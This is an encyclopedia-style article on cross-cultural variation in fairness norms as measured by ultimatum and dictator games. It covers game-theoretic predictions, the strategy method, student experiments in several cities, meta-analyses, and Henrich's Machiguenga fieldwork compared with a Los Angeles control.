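# Cross-cultural variation in fairness norms measured by ultimatum and dictator games

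## The two games and what a fairness norm is

The ultimatum game and the dictator game are short experiments in which people divide real money with an anonymous partner. Economists first ran the ultimatum game in the late 1970s, with students at the University of Cologne, to test bargaining theory. Anthropologists later took both games to foragers, herders and small farmers on several continents, because fixed rules and real stakes let them compare behaviour across societies. They found that in some populations most people offer about half and refuse small shares, while in others people offer much less and rarely refuse.

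Researchers still disagree about what those differences show about human fairness. People in two places may want different things, or they may want much the same things but live under different customs, which they bring to an odd situation a visiting researcher has set up. The question has recently come up for language models too, since they learn from text that people wrote and may or may not pick up a single idea of a fair split from it.

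### The rules

In the ultimatum game, the experimenter pairs two people who don't learn each other's identity and provisionally gives one of them, the proposer, a sum such as ten coins. The proposer offers some of the coins to the other player, the responder, who knows the size of the whole sum. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. There is no haggling and no second round. Expressing offers as percentages, such as 40% for four coins out of ten, makes it possible to compare a game for dollars in Los Angeles with a game for shillings in Kenya.

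The dictator game drops the refusal. The proposer divides the ten coins and the other player has no say.

In the field versions that Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004) describe in *Overview and Synthesis*, the sum was worth at least a day's local wage. Players were anonymous to one another but not to the experimenter, which affects how to interpret a generous offer.

### What a player who cares only for money would do

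Suppose that both players care only about getting as many coins as they can, and each knows this about the other. Game theorists solve such a game by working backward from the last move, as Osborne (2004) does in the textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*. The responder moves last and accepts any offer of at least one coin, because rejecting it would leave them with none. The proposer can predict this and gains nothing by offering more than one coin, so the proposer offers one and keeps nine.

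A responder gets nothing from an offer of zero whether they accept or refuse it, so self-interest doesn't determine their choice. If the responder would accept zero, a self-interested proposer offers zero. Otherwise, the proposer offers one coin. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) note in *Learning To Be Imperfect* that when players deal in whole cents, this reasoning never leaves the responder with more than one cent. With ten coins, the responder gets at most one coin, or 10%. In the dictator game, a self-interested proposer keeps everything because the other player cannot refuse.

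Such a solution is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It gives each player a plan that is their best choice at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. In 2004, Henrich and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of subjects had violated the equilibrium prediction in every ultimatum experiment up to then.

### Why many other divisions are stable

The prediction depends heavily on those points that play never reaches. If we ignore them and ask only whether either player could do better by changing their own plan while the other's stays fixed, many divisions pass. A pair of plans that passes this weaker test is a Nash equilibrium.

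Suppose the responder plans to refuse any offer below four coins, and the proposer offers four and keeps six. Neither player can gain by changing only their own plan. If the proposer offered three, the responder would refuse and the proposer would get nothing, while offering five would leave the proposer with only five. If the responder lowered the minimum to two, they would still receive four, and if they raised it to five, they would have to refuse the offer and get nothing.

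The same reasoning applies to numbers other than four. If the lowest offer the responder will accept is *m*, a proposer who knows this earns 10 − *m* by offering *m*, less by offering more, and nothing by offering less. The responder cannot do better than accept *m*. So every *m* from one to nine gives a stable pair of plans. Ten does too, but only because the proposer then earns nothing whatever the offer. Gale and colleagues analyze the same game with a pie of 40 units, leaving aside offers of zero. They count forty such pairs, and only the pair with an offer of one unit is subgame-perfect.

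The usual objection is that refusing three coins is an empty threat, because a responder who wanted money would take them if offered. Gale and colleagues accept this logic but doubt that it predicts behaviour, because they think people learn to play by trial and error and seldom by deduction. When every proposer offers four coins, a responder who would refuse three loses no money by it and has little reason to change. In their simulations of learning populations, play often settled well away from the one-unit offer.

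This leaves room for local conventions. Imagine two villages whose people care equally about money. In one, proposers offer four coins and responders refuse anything less; in the other, the figure is two. Both arrangements are stable, and they can differ even if the villagers are equally generous. A proposer who kept the old habit after moving from the four-coin village to the two-coin village would give away two coins more than necessary, while one who moved the other way would be refused and get nothing. A fairness convention is a division like these that a population has settled on, although others would also have been stable.

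Real populations are less uniform. Suppose that half of all responders would take two coins, seven in ten would take three, and everyone would take four. An offer of two then earns the proposer 8 × 0.5 = 4 coins on average, an offer of three earns 7 × 0.7 = 4.9, and an offer of four earns 6. Four coins is therefore the income-maximising offer, the one that earns a proposer the most on average given how responders in that group behave. A proposer who knew a responder's minimum would never offer less, so, as Osborne points out, theorists need some variation of this kind, hidden from the proposer, to explain why refusals happen at all.

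None of this applies to the dictator game. The responder cannot refuse, so a proposer who cares only for money keeps all ten coins in either village. If people in one place give more in the dictator game than people elsewhere, something other than what responders will accept must explain the difference.

### Asking responders in advance

To find out where responders draw the line, a researcher has to see how they treat low offers, and proposers may make very few of those. The strategy method gets round the difficulty. The responder accepts or refuses every possible offer before learning the actual one, and the answer to the actual offer then binds both players. A responder's sheet for ten coins might look like this:

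| Coins offered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |

This responder's minimum acceptable offer, or rejection threshold, is four coins, or 40%. If the proposer has offered three, both get nothing. Some researchers skip the sheet and ask only for the threshold, which assumes that anyone who would take four coins would also take five. However, in *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) used a full list of twelve possible offers with farmers in southern China, and one of their 20 responders would take 40% but not 50%.

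The economist Reinhard Selten introduced a more elaborate version of the procedure in 1967. Brandts and Charness (2011) review this history in *The strategy versus the direct-response method* and describe an experiment with 66 pairs in which only five first movers made the choice that passed the decision to their partner. Live decisions would have given researchers five responses to study, while the strategy method gave them 66. The extra responses matter even more in a hamlet with a few dozen willing adults.

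People may not answer a list as they would answer a live offer. Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons of the two procedures. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference and nine were mixed. People seemed to punish a good deal less under the strategy method, in which they fill in a list. Refusing an offer is a form of punishment, so this suggests that responders should refuse less often when they use a list. But Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, found that responders who filled in a list refused about 20 percentage points more often in an online game over 50 cents. In a laboratory game over one euro in Magdeburg, the gap was 18 points after adjusting for the size of the offer.

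A far larger online experiment, *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), had more than 8,000 participants and found no effect on refusals of unfair offers. It found fewer refusals of fair offers, probably because participants made fewer mistakes. This is reassuring about low offers, but proposers had only two choices, so the experiment cannot show whether a long list shifts the threshold. For now, it seems safest to compare thresholds only between groups that answered in the same way.

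### Why someone might offer 40%

Proposers can offer four coins for quite different reasons. One is inequality aversion, the economists' term for a preference for equal payoffs strong enough that a person gives up money to get closer to them. A proposer with a moderate amount of it might stop one coin short of half.

Another proposer may be entirely selfish and make the same offer because they expect responders to refuse anything less. Osborne calls this fear rational, because responders often do refuse small offers. Nobody can refuse in the dictator game, so a proposer who offers 40% in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game probably made the first offer to avoid rejection. Henrich and colleagues use the two games together to distinguish a "sense of fairness" from a "fear of rejection". Those two labels don't cover everything, though, because people may give in the dictator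 game for reasons other than a liking for equal outcomes.

A proposer's offer may come from a rule learned in other settings and applied without much thought. Gale and colleagues expect this of people who are new to the ultimatum game. Everyday bargaining is seldom anonymous, so refusing an offer can protect a reputation for toughness. In a shop, a refusal may only mean that the customer will look for a better price elsewhere. People can carry these habits into their first game in the laboratory, where the reasons for them no longer hold. Osborne thought the experiments up to 2004 fitted this explanation about as well as one based on preferences.

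The last possibility is that the proposer wants to look good to the experimenter, who usually sees every decision. Researchers test this with a double-blind version, in which players know that the experimenters cannot find out who gave what. In *Introduction, Project History, and Guide to the Volume*, Ensminger and Henrich report double-blind dictator games at three sites. The Orma and the Samburu in Kenya were just as generous in this version, so a wish to impress the experimenter is a poor explanation of what they gave. Secrecy had a significantly larger effect among adults in rural Missouri than in Kenya, though a smaller one than it usually has among American undergraduates. Ensminger and Henrich suggest that the effect may be absent in the developing world when experimenter and player belong to different ethnic groups, but two populations are limited evidence for this.

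### Norms, preferences and expectations

A fairness norm is a rule about how to divide things, which members of a group follow, expect others to follow and think others expect them to follow. This simplifies the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. In *The Rules We Live By* (2006), a rule is a social norm in a population when enough people know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it on the condition that they believe enough others follow it and enough others expect them to. Some people must also believe that others may reward or punish them, while the rest need only feel that the expectation is legitimate. Bicchieri leaves "enough" open because the number of others required differs from person to person.

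The conditions distinguish a norm from a preference. Suppose someone gives away four coins in the dictator game, then learns that nobody else gives more than one and that nobody expects more. They would keep giving four if they simply liked equal outcomes, but would stop if they had been following a norm. Researchers cannot tell which is the case from a single play of the game.

Norms depend on what people in a population expect of one another, so the same rule can be a norm in one village and not in the next. A norm can also exist without showing in behaviour. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported that the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers, would mend a leaking roof at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return. An observer would have seen few favours exchanged, but working at night makes sense only if everyone recognised a duty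 to repay help.

To learn whether a norm explains an offer, researchers also have to ask about beliefs. Yan and colleagues did this among the Derung, a people of Yunnan province. In the village they studied, several households often farm a plot together and by custom divide the harvest equally among households, even when one supplied more workers. The researchers framed an ultimatum game as dividing a harvest of 25 kilograms of rice. In one version, the proposer's household had supplied two workers and the responder's one, so the responder would get about 34% if they split the rice by labour and 50% if they followed the custom. Twelve of the 21 proposers offered 50%. Fifteen of the 21 thought a split by labour was best, but nine of those 15 still offered 50%.

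In a survey after the game, 51 of 72 villagers correctly guessed that most others favoured a split by labour. Proposers could have offered less with little risk of refusal, since 19 of 20 responders were willing to take 34%, the same number as were willing to take 50%. Yan and colleagues did not measure what proposers expected responders to accept, but no proposer mentioned a fear of refusal. Eight proposers preferred a split by labour, believed that most others did too, and still offered half. When asked why, all eight talked about following tradition.

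Anyone who saw only the offers would have attributed them to a preference for equality between households. The Derung rule is a borderline case under the three-part definition. People follow it and know that others do, but few seem to think that others insist on it. Of 60 interviewees, 57 either could not say how fellow villagers would react to someone who proposed a split by labour or thought they would not care. Yan and colleagues call the rule a descriptive norm, which people follow because everyone does.

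Later studies use the third-party punishment game to test whether bystanders will pay to enforce a rule. A proposer divides ten coins as in the dictator game, and a third player, who has five coins, may spend some of them to punish the proposer. If both cared only about money, the third player would never pay to punish, so the proposer would offer nothing.

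## Laboratory experiments in industrial societies

### The Cologne experiment

In *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, Güth and Kocher (2013) describe how the first ultimatum experiment began. In September 1977, Werner Güth's first month as a professor in Cologne, the organisers of a workshop offered money to anyone who would run experiments, and Güth took 1,000 German marks. He kept the game simple because people in many bargaining experiments of the time sat face to face and talked freely, so attraction or old acquaintance could affect the result. Psychologists had already found that people often allocated rewards fairly, and the new question was whether they would still do so when the other person could reject the offer.

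Güth published the results in 1982 with Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, two students who had helped to run the sessions. Twenty-one pairs divided sums of 4 to 10 marks. According to Falk's summary in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, proposers offered 37% on average, seven of the 21 offered exactly half, and every offer was above one mark. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. A week later, when the players had some experience, the average offer fell to 32%, slightly closer to the game-theoretic prediction, and only two proposers offered half. Responders moved further from the prediction, refusing five of the 21 offers.

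### The pattern in later experiments

Thousands of experiments with the game and its variants followed. Henrich writes in *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior* that in industrial societies the average offer is usually between 40% and 50%, the most common offer is half, and responders often refuse offers below 20%. In *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, Krakovská, Hanel and Broom (2025) put average offers at 30 to 40% and say that responders refuse offers below 20% about half the time. Güth and Kocher say that acceptance falls almost to zero in that range. The disagreement about refusals is unsurprising, because proposers make so few low offers that most experiments include only a handful of them.

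These refusals are frequent enough that low offers earn proposers less on average than higher ones. Güth and Kocher report that the income-maximising offer is either half or around 40% of the stake. The usual offers are therefore close to those a selfish proposer would make if they knew how responders were likely to react.

The equal split also depends on where the money comes from. In the standard game it is a windfall that neither player has a better claim to. In the mid-1980s, Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles. Players paid about twice as much to be proposer as to be responder, and then hardly anyone split the money equally. Offers clustered around a third, which matches the two-to-one ratio of the prices. Equal splits also became less common when Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues gave the proposer's role to whoever did better on a quiz. The students in these experiments seem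 to have treated equal division as right when nobody had earned anything, but not when somebody had.

### Four cities

In a 1991 study, Alvin Roth, Vesna Prasnikar, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Shmuel Zamir compared how students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo played the ultimatum game. The students played ten rounds, with a new partner each time.

Offers may differ between cities for reasons unrelated to fairness. The same sum may buy more in one city than in another, a word in the instructions may sound friendlier in translation, and the local experimenter may put students at ease or make them nervous. Roth and colleagues controlled for the size of the stakes and differences in translation, and tested for experimenter effects. Players in every city divided 1,000 tokens, so that offers would not cluster at round numbers in the local currency.

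Roth and colleagues also ran a market game in all four cities, in which several proposers competed to have a single responder accept their offer. A proposer who is outbid gets nothing, so self-interest leads proposers to bid each other up until the responder receives almost everything, the opposite of the self-interested result in the ordinary game. Students in the four cities behaved much the same in the market game. Roth and colleagues reasoned that if poor translation or an odd experimenter had been distorting students' choices, it should have distorted them in this game too. The argument is good but not conclusive, because competition leaves people little room to act on a small misunderstanding or a wish to please.

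In the ultimatum game the cities did differ. Henrich's figures for the first round in three of them are as follows:

| City | Pairs | Average offer | Most common offer | Offers refused | Refusals of offers below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 27 | 45% | 50% | 22% | 0 of 1 |
| Tokyo | 29 | 45% | 50% | 24% | 2 of 4 |
| Jerusalem | 30 | 36% | 50% | 33% | 5 of 7 |

The most common offer in all three cities was half, and the average was lower in Jerusalem because of a longer tail of small offers. That gap is uncertain because each city had only about thirty pairs. Henrich compared the full distributions of offers in Pittsburgh and Jerusalem and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.16).

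Roth and colleagues based their comparison on the tenth round, after the players had had time to learn. By then the most common offer was still half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but it had dropped to 40% in Jerusalem and to 40 or 45% in Tokyo. Responders in the two cities with lower offers did not refuse more often than the others. Roth and colleagues inferred that the groups differed in what they regarded as a reasonable offer, and that proposers and responders in each city more or less agreed about it. If students in Jerusalem had simply been tougher bargainers, they would have made low offers as proposers but refused them as responders, and more deals would have failed. Roth and colleagues tentatively suggested culture as the source of the difference.

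The first-round results fit this explanation less well. Responders in Jerusalem rejected a third of all offers in that round, so proposers and responders there are unlikely to have arrived with a shared idea of what was reasonable. They may have developed one during the session, as the learning players in Gale and colleagues' simulations settled on a division by trial and error. In that case, part of the difference between cities would come from conventions that formed in the laboratory, perhaps from slightly different starting points.

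Costa-Gomes and Zauner later re-analysed the four-city data in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, looking for the source of the difference in people's preferences. They fitted a model in which players care about their own money, the other player's money and uncertainty about the payoff. On average, responders in all four countries put a negative value on what the proposer earned. This would explain why people refused money in every city, but it leaves open why the offers they would refuse differed between cities.

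### Higher stakes in Yogyakarta

The sums in these experiments were small, and students who turn down a share of ten dollars might behave differently if refusing cost them a month's rent. Cameron, in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, tested this in 1994 with students at Gadjah Mada University in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, where a research budget went much further than in the United States.

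Every group first played for 5,000 rupiah, which bought about as much as $10 to $15 did in America. In the second round, 29 pairs played for 5,000 again, which showed how much people changed from experience alone. Another 35 pairs played for 40,000 rupiah, and 37 pairs played for 200,000, about three times what the average participant spent in a month. Students didn't learn of the increase until the second round began.

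Proposers hardly changed their offers when the stakes rose. The average offer in the second round was 40% among those still playing for 5,000 rupiah, 45% at 40,000 and 42% at 200,000, and the differences were not statistically significant. In the group that moved up to 200,000, the number of proposers offering less than 20% fell from nine of 37 in the first round to three in the second. Cameron suggests that proposers feared losing a large sum, since people may become more careful as the amount at risk grows.

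Responders became more willing to accept offers at higher stakes, but the evidence is weaker than people often assume. They accepted about 90% of offers in the two high-stakes games and 69% in the repeated low-stakes game, but the high-stakes offers were also somewhat better. When Cameron adjusted for the size of the offer, responders playing for 200,000 rupiah were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a given share than those still playing for 5,000. That difference was barely significant on a one-sided test, and the three groups did not differ significantly when tested together. A few responders still refused large sums, including one student who turned down 41,000 rupiah, roughly a month's spending.

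A fourth group of 40 pairs played for imaginary money. Their average offer was similar, but responders refused much more often, accepting only about half of the offers. Refusing on principle costs responders nothing when the money is imaginary, so what people say they would do may differ from what they do when real money is at stake.

In Cameron's low-stakes games, the Yogyakarta students offered 43% on average in the first round, and neither their offers nor their acceptance rate differed significantly from those in two American experiments with $10. Slonim and Roth also varied the stakes, by a factor of 25, in the Slovak Republic in 1994, and their results agree with Cameron's where the two can be compared. However, their proposers played repeatedly and seem to have learned to offer less over time when the stakes were high.

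### Differences between countries in the pooled results

By the early 2000s there were enough experiments to ask whether countries differed consistently, but individual comparisons had begun to conflict. Roth and colleagues had found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, but Nancy Buchan and colleagues, who compared students in Pennsylvania and Tokyo in 1999, found the reverse. Akira Okada and Arno Riedl found no difference between Vienna and Kyoto. Each study used only one city per country, so nobody could tell whether Pittsburgh differed more from Jerusalem than from New York.

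Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers covering 25 countries, though 28 of the results were American. Proposers offered 40.4% of the stake on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Rejection rates varied much more between experiments than offers did.

Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant differences in offers between regions of the world. For a given offer, however, responders in Asia refused more often than those in the United States, and those in the eastern United States refused more often than those in the west. The difference within the United States makes it harder to attribute the difference between Asia and the United States to national culture. The analysis also grouped Indonesia, Japan, Mongolia and Papua New Guinea as "Asia", though these countries have little else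 in common.

Oosterbeek and colleagues then tested measures of culture instead of geographic region. Geert Hofstede had scored countries on individualism and on "power distance", the degree to which people with little power expect and accept inequality of power. Oosterbeek and colleagues predicted lower offers in individualist countries and fewer refusals where power distance was high, but found neither pattern. Trust in other people, approval of competition, average income and income inequality did not predict how people played either. Only respect for authority, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart had used to compare countries, was associated with behaviour. Where people respected authority more, proposers offered less, but responders were no more willing to accept a given offer. Scores for respect for authority were available for only 13 of the 25 countries, and one association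 among a dozen or so could easily be a coincidence.

Features of the experiment explained the results about as well as features of the country. Proposers offered more when they were new to the game. Refusal rates were about 13 percentage points higher in groups that used the strategy method, which agrees with Chen and Schonger's experiments but is contrary to the general tendency Brandts and Charness found for punishment. Larger sums lowered offers slightly, by less than six points between the smallest stakes in the collection and the largest. They also lowered refusals, but responders cared far more about their share than about the amount. Making the whole sum 48% larger reduced refusals only as much as raising the offer by one percentage point.

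Christoph Engel published a similar analysis of dictator games in 2011, covering more than a hundred papers and 616 experimental conditions. People gave away 28% on average, but few individuals gave close to that amount. Over a third gave nothing, about a sixth gave exactly half, and around 5% gave everything. The average is well below the 40% typical of ultimatum games, which suggests that fear of refusal accounts for part of an ultimatum offer. The first experiment to compare the two games directly had already pointed to the same conclusion.

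Two details of procedure make the 28% figure less reliable than it looks. First, in some dictator experiments only half the participants make a decision, while in others everyone decides and the experimenter later picks whose decision counts. For years researchers seldom distinguished between these designs. Second, some experiments let the proposer take money from the other player as well as give it. Engel found no significant effect of this option, but according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Zhang and Ortmann found a substantial one in 2014, while confirming most of Engel's other results. If people give less merely because they can also take, then gifts in the ordinary game partly reflect the fact that giving is the only way to show decency.

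Culture scores have predicted results better in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game. In *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, Marini and Ulivieri (2024) combined earlier meta-analyses of dictator games, a tax-evasion game and a task involving lists of prices. A country's individualism predicted results once they controlled for economic development and cultural diversity within the country. This seems to conflict with Oosterbeek and colleagues, who found no effect of individualism on ultimatum offers, possibly because those offers also depend on what responders will accept, which could hide a difference in generosity that the dictator game reveals. The conflict may also be due to the different controls used in the two analyses.

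### Adults outside the university

Most participants in these experiments were students. Engel found that students gave less in the dictator game than other adults, and that giving rose with age. The student average is therefore not a reliable estimate of the national average.

It is harder to say whether the same is true of the ultimatum game. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that the kind of participant made no difference, but they compared groups made up mainly of economics or business students with everyone else, including students of other subjects. When a paper didn't state what its participants studied, they assumed the participants came from its authors' own department. The result is decent evidence that economics students don't play differently from other people, but little evidence about how shopkeepers or pensioners play. The gap in the dictator game means that in any comparison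 of American students with farmers abroad, an effect of age or occupation could be mistaken for an effect of culture.

Large surveys avoid this problem by questioning representative samples. The Global Preferences Survey, published in 2018, covered about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Participants didn't play either game. Instead, interviewers measured altruism by asking how willing people were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and how much of an unexpected windfall, worth about 1,000 euros in Germany, they would donate. Answers varied substantially between countries, but more within them. Cameron's results give some reason to worry that the money was imaginary, although the researchers had chosen questions whose answers predicted students' choices for real money in Bonn. Donating to charity also differs from splitting a sum with an equal, so the answers measure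 generosity better than they measure fairness norms.

Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden measured fairness more directly by removing self-interest from the decision. In their task, two workers did a job and one received all the earnings. A third person, called the spectator, could move some of the money to the other worker. The spectator gained nothing either way and did not have to worry about a refusal. In one version luck determined who got the money, in another the more productive worker got it, and in a third luck determined who got it but moving money reduced the total. The workers were real people, and the spectators' choices could determine their pay.

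A 2020 study of representative samples of Americans and Norwegians found that Americans left considerably more inequality in place. The two groups gave similar weight to the cost of redistribution, so they disagreed about what was fair. Both countries are rich and have long relied on markets, and students in either might well offer close to half in an ultimatum game.

The same researchers, with Erik Sørensen, then ran the task with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. In most of the world, the source of an inequality mattered more to spectators than the cost of removing it. Countries still differed widely, largely because people disagreed about whether the more productive worker deserved to keep more. The standard ultimatum game cannot detect this disagreement because neither player has earned the money, so someone who believes in rewarding merit and someone who believes in equal shares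 have the same reason to offer half. Güth and Tietz's auctions with German students had provided a hint of this thirty years earlier.

### What student samples could not show

Students in Pittsburgh, Tokyo and Yogyakarta offered around 40%, which gave economists some reason to think they had found something general about people. According to Henrich, many responded with models in which humans have an innate sense of fairness, an innate taste for punishing unfairness at their own expense, or both. But these students had all spent a dozen years or more in school, lived in or near cities, and bought most of what they used from people they didn't know. If that way of life teaches people to split a windfall with a stranger roughly in half, an experimenter could visit a hundred more universities and find the same offers at nearly all of them. Adding older people from the same cities would broaden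 the range of ages and occupations, but they too had grown up buying and selling. Testing whether the habit came from this way of life would require running the game among people who grew or caught most of their own food and seldom dealt with strangers.

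## The Machiguenga experiment and its Los Angeles control

Joseph Henrich, then a graduate student in anthropology at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), first ran the ultimatum game among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon in the summer of 1995. He had been working with them and wanted to know why they cooperated so little. According to Ensminger and Henrich, he had learned of the game the winter before in a seminar given by the anthropologist Robert Boyd, and both men expected the Machiguenga to play like everyone else.

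### Life in Camisea

The Machiguenga traditionally lived as single families or in small hamlets of relatives scattered through the forest. They hunted, fished, gathered and grew manioc, a starchy root. Henrich calls Machiguenga society "family-level" because each family can produce its own food and clothing and doesn't rely on other families or on institutions for its welfare. People share mostly within the extended family and hardly ever cooperate beyond it. The main exception is fishing with poison, when many people dam a stream together. Henrich and Smith (2004) report in *Comparative Experimental Evidence from Machiguenga, Mapuche, Huinca, and American Populations* that even then, each family takes as many fish as it can and nobody evens out the catch.

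By the 1990s, missionaries, markets and government schools had drawn most Machiguenga into villages of about 300 people. Many had begun growing coffee and cocoa for sale or working occasionally for logging and oil companies, and they needed cash for machetes, salt, sugar and steel axes. But the nearest town was at least eight hours away by river, and people almost never traded with strangers. In the wet season many families left the village for gardens two or three hours away.

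### How Henrich ran the game

Camisea, the village where Henrich worked, had about 70 adults in 36 households from roughly 12 extended families. On the first day he gathered 12 men aged 18 to 30 for "a fun game for money" and explained it from a simple script in Spanish, their second language. A bilingual schoolteacher then explained it again in Machiguenga and showed them the money. Each man came alone into Henrich's hut, heard a third explanation and answered practice questions about imaginary offers. He had to get at least two right before he learned his role and made a decision, with 20 soles (about 2.3 days' pay from the companies) in view.

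Starting the next day, Henrich chose 30 more players at random from his survey of the village and taught them the game one at a time, usually at home. Most had already heard about it. He left out several people who still could not answer the practice questions after more than half an hour of explanation. He assigned most roles at random, but made the first five players proposers so that none of the original 12 could guess who his partner was. In total, 28 men and 14 women played in 21 pairs, and each player knew only that the partner was someone else from Camisea.

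Proposers offered so little, and responders refused so rarely, that Henrich wondered whether something had gone wrong with the procedure. On the advice of the economist Colin Camerer, he and Boyd obtained money for a control experiment in the United States. If Americans also made low offers under the same procedure, the procedure was probably the cause.

### What the control matched

The control group was 15 pairs of graduate students in UCLA's anthropology department. Each pair divided $160, which was also about 2.3 days' pay at the university's rate for student readers. The department had about 70 members, about the same as the adult population of Camisea, and Henrich told the students that their partner was also in the department. The average age of players was about 26 in both places. Henrich taught the students the game one at a time, using an English version of the script with the same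 pattern of examples and practice questions. Both groups knew him and might have to deal with him again.

Henrich could not remove other differences between the groups. Seventy people who share a department are not much like seventy villagers who live side by side and are often related. The students had spent most of their lives in classrooms, while the villagers were learning the game partly in a second language. Henrich also worked alone in Los Angeles, whereas the schoolteacher helped him in Camisea. His 2000 paper describes the teacher as an educated Machiguenga, while Henrich and Smith say he was a mestizo (a person of mixed descent) who taught there. Either way, players in Camisea, unlike the students, may have made their choices in front of someone with local standing.

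### Offers and refusals

| | Camisea | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 21 | 15 |
| Average offer | 26% | 48% |
| Most common offer | 15% | 50% |
| Spread of offers (standard deviation) | 14 points | 6.5 points |
| Offers refused | 1 | 0 |
| Offers below 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Refusals of offers below 20% | 1 | none to refuse |

All but one of the Los Angeles proposers offered half, and judging from the average and spread, the exception offered about a quarter. In Camisea, nearly three-quarters of proposers offered three or five soles. Henrich calculated that a difference this large between the groups would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times, so the small samples are unlikely to explain it.

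The size of the gap depends on the comparison group. Offers in Los Angeles were high even by American standards, and Henrich and Smith concede that anthropology students may care more about economic equality than other students do. In reply, they cite a $100 game in which employees of a Kansas City publishing company offered 46.5% on average. But first-round offers in Jerusalem averaged just ten points above Camisea's, compared with 22 for Los Angeles, and the difference between Jerusalem and Camisea was barely significant on a test of typical offers (p = 0.049).

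Camisea differs more clearly from Jerusalem in its refusals. The Los Angeles control can't be used for this comparison because no responder there received a very low offer. Only two student groups had received enough offers below 20%. Responders in Jerusalem refused five of seven such offers, and those in Cameron's low-stakes games in Yogyakarta refused nine of 15. Responders in Camisea refused one of ten, a significantly lower rate than in either student group. Fisher's exact test, which allows for the small samples, gives p-values of about 0.03 and 0.02 respectively.

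However, both student groups played for much smaller sums, and people may be less willing to refuse a low share when it is worth half a day's pay. Cameron found some sign of this, but the effect was too small to explain the whole difference in refusals.

### What the players said

Machiguenga responders had trouble explaining why they accepted low offers. Several told Henrich that they would take any money, however much the proposer was keeping. They seemed to think being the responder was just bad luck, and didn't feel cheated. The Los Angeles students said they would refuse unfair offers, which usually meant less than 25%, and a few said they would refuse anything under half. They may have overstated their willingness to refuse, since the students in Cameron's experiment refused far more often when the money was imaginary.

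Proposers in the two places also gave different reasons for their offers. Henrich and Smith found that about 60% of those in Los Angeles mentioned fairness, about 53% mentioned the risk of refusal, and a third mentioned both. Some thought most people would accept less than half but wanted to be sure of getting their $80. In Camisea, only four of the 21 proposers mentioned fairness.

The few villagers who offered half called it fair and said their neighbours would certainly have accepted less, so fear of refusal cannot explain their offers. All of them had had more contact with Westerners than other villagers, especially with North American evangelical missionaries, and Henrich suggests that they had picked up a Western idea of fairness. He also writes that an offer of 15% seemed quite fair to most Machiguenga, but this is harder to judge because most of them said so little about their reasons.

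Henrich and Smith later looked for the same pattern in data on the players' households. Proposers whose households had more land under cash crops offered more (a correlation of 0.48 among 19 players). People who grow such crops tend to speak better Spanish, trade more with outsiders and spend more time in Peruvian towns, so Henrich and Smith take the correlation as a sign that contact changes norms. The correlation was no longer significant after they adjusted for age and sex. Better Spanish may also have helped these players follow the instructions, so their higher offers could reflect a better understanding of the game.

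### Could the procedure explain the result?

The players all came from one village, Camisea, many were related, and they had been talking about the game. A rumour about how to play could have spread and lowered offers. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, report no difference between the men who learned the game as a group and the players who learned it at home. This is mildly reassuring, but both sets were so small that only a large difference would have shown up. Henrich's original paper does not solve the problem of relying on one village, and makes its conclusion conditional on similar results elsewhere.

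Henrich's position as a comparatively rich foreigner handing out money may also have affected the results. Henrich argues that it should have raised offers, since villagers would want to look good in front of someone with useful things to give away, and students give less when the experimenter can't see what they do. If his tone or expression had encouraged low offers, the Los Angeles students should have made them too. These arguments defend the result well for proposers but less well for responders, who may have refused less often because they wanted to please him or thought it rude or foolish to turn down a visitor's money. Henrich and colleagues admit that the Los Angeles game was not a complete control for the experimenter's influence. The later double-blind games in Kenya and Missouri don't resolve this, because they were dictator games and didn't include the Machiguenga.

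The most serious difficulty may be that the game was hard to explain. In *Foundations of Human Sociality*, a review essay on the larger project that grew out of this experiment, Samuelson (2005) asks how researchers can control the variation in spoken instructions, or work with players who may struggle with simple arithmetic. In Camisea some players needed many more examples than others, and an example can suggest what a normal offer looks like. As a safeguard, Henrich required every player to pass the practice questions.

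Some further evidence comes from the Mapuche, farmers in southern Chile with whom Henrich repeated the procedure. He scored each Mapuche player on arithmetic and understanding of the game's strategy, and Henrich and Smith found that players with middling scores behaved no differently from those with the top score. They also say that the Machiguenga learned the games faster than the Mapuche. But they had excluded the players with the lowest scores, so the comparison between scores can't show how confused people play. Henrich also didn't report how many people he turned away in Camisea. If they were mostly villagers with little Spanish or contact with outsiders, the cash-crop correlation suggests that they would have offered less than average, so excluding them would have made Camisea look more like Los Angeles than it was.

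### Does the difference come from culture?

Henrich attributes the difference to culture, by which he means rules of behaviour that people learn from others in their group. The control makes the script, the stakes and the players' ages unlikely explanations. But the two groups also differ in schooling, wealth, kinship and experience of trade, and the control can't show which of these matters.

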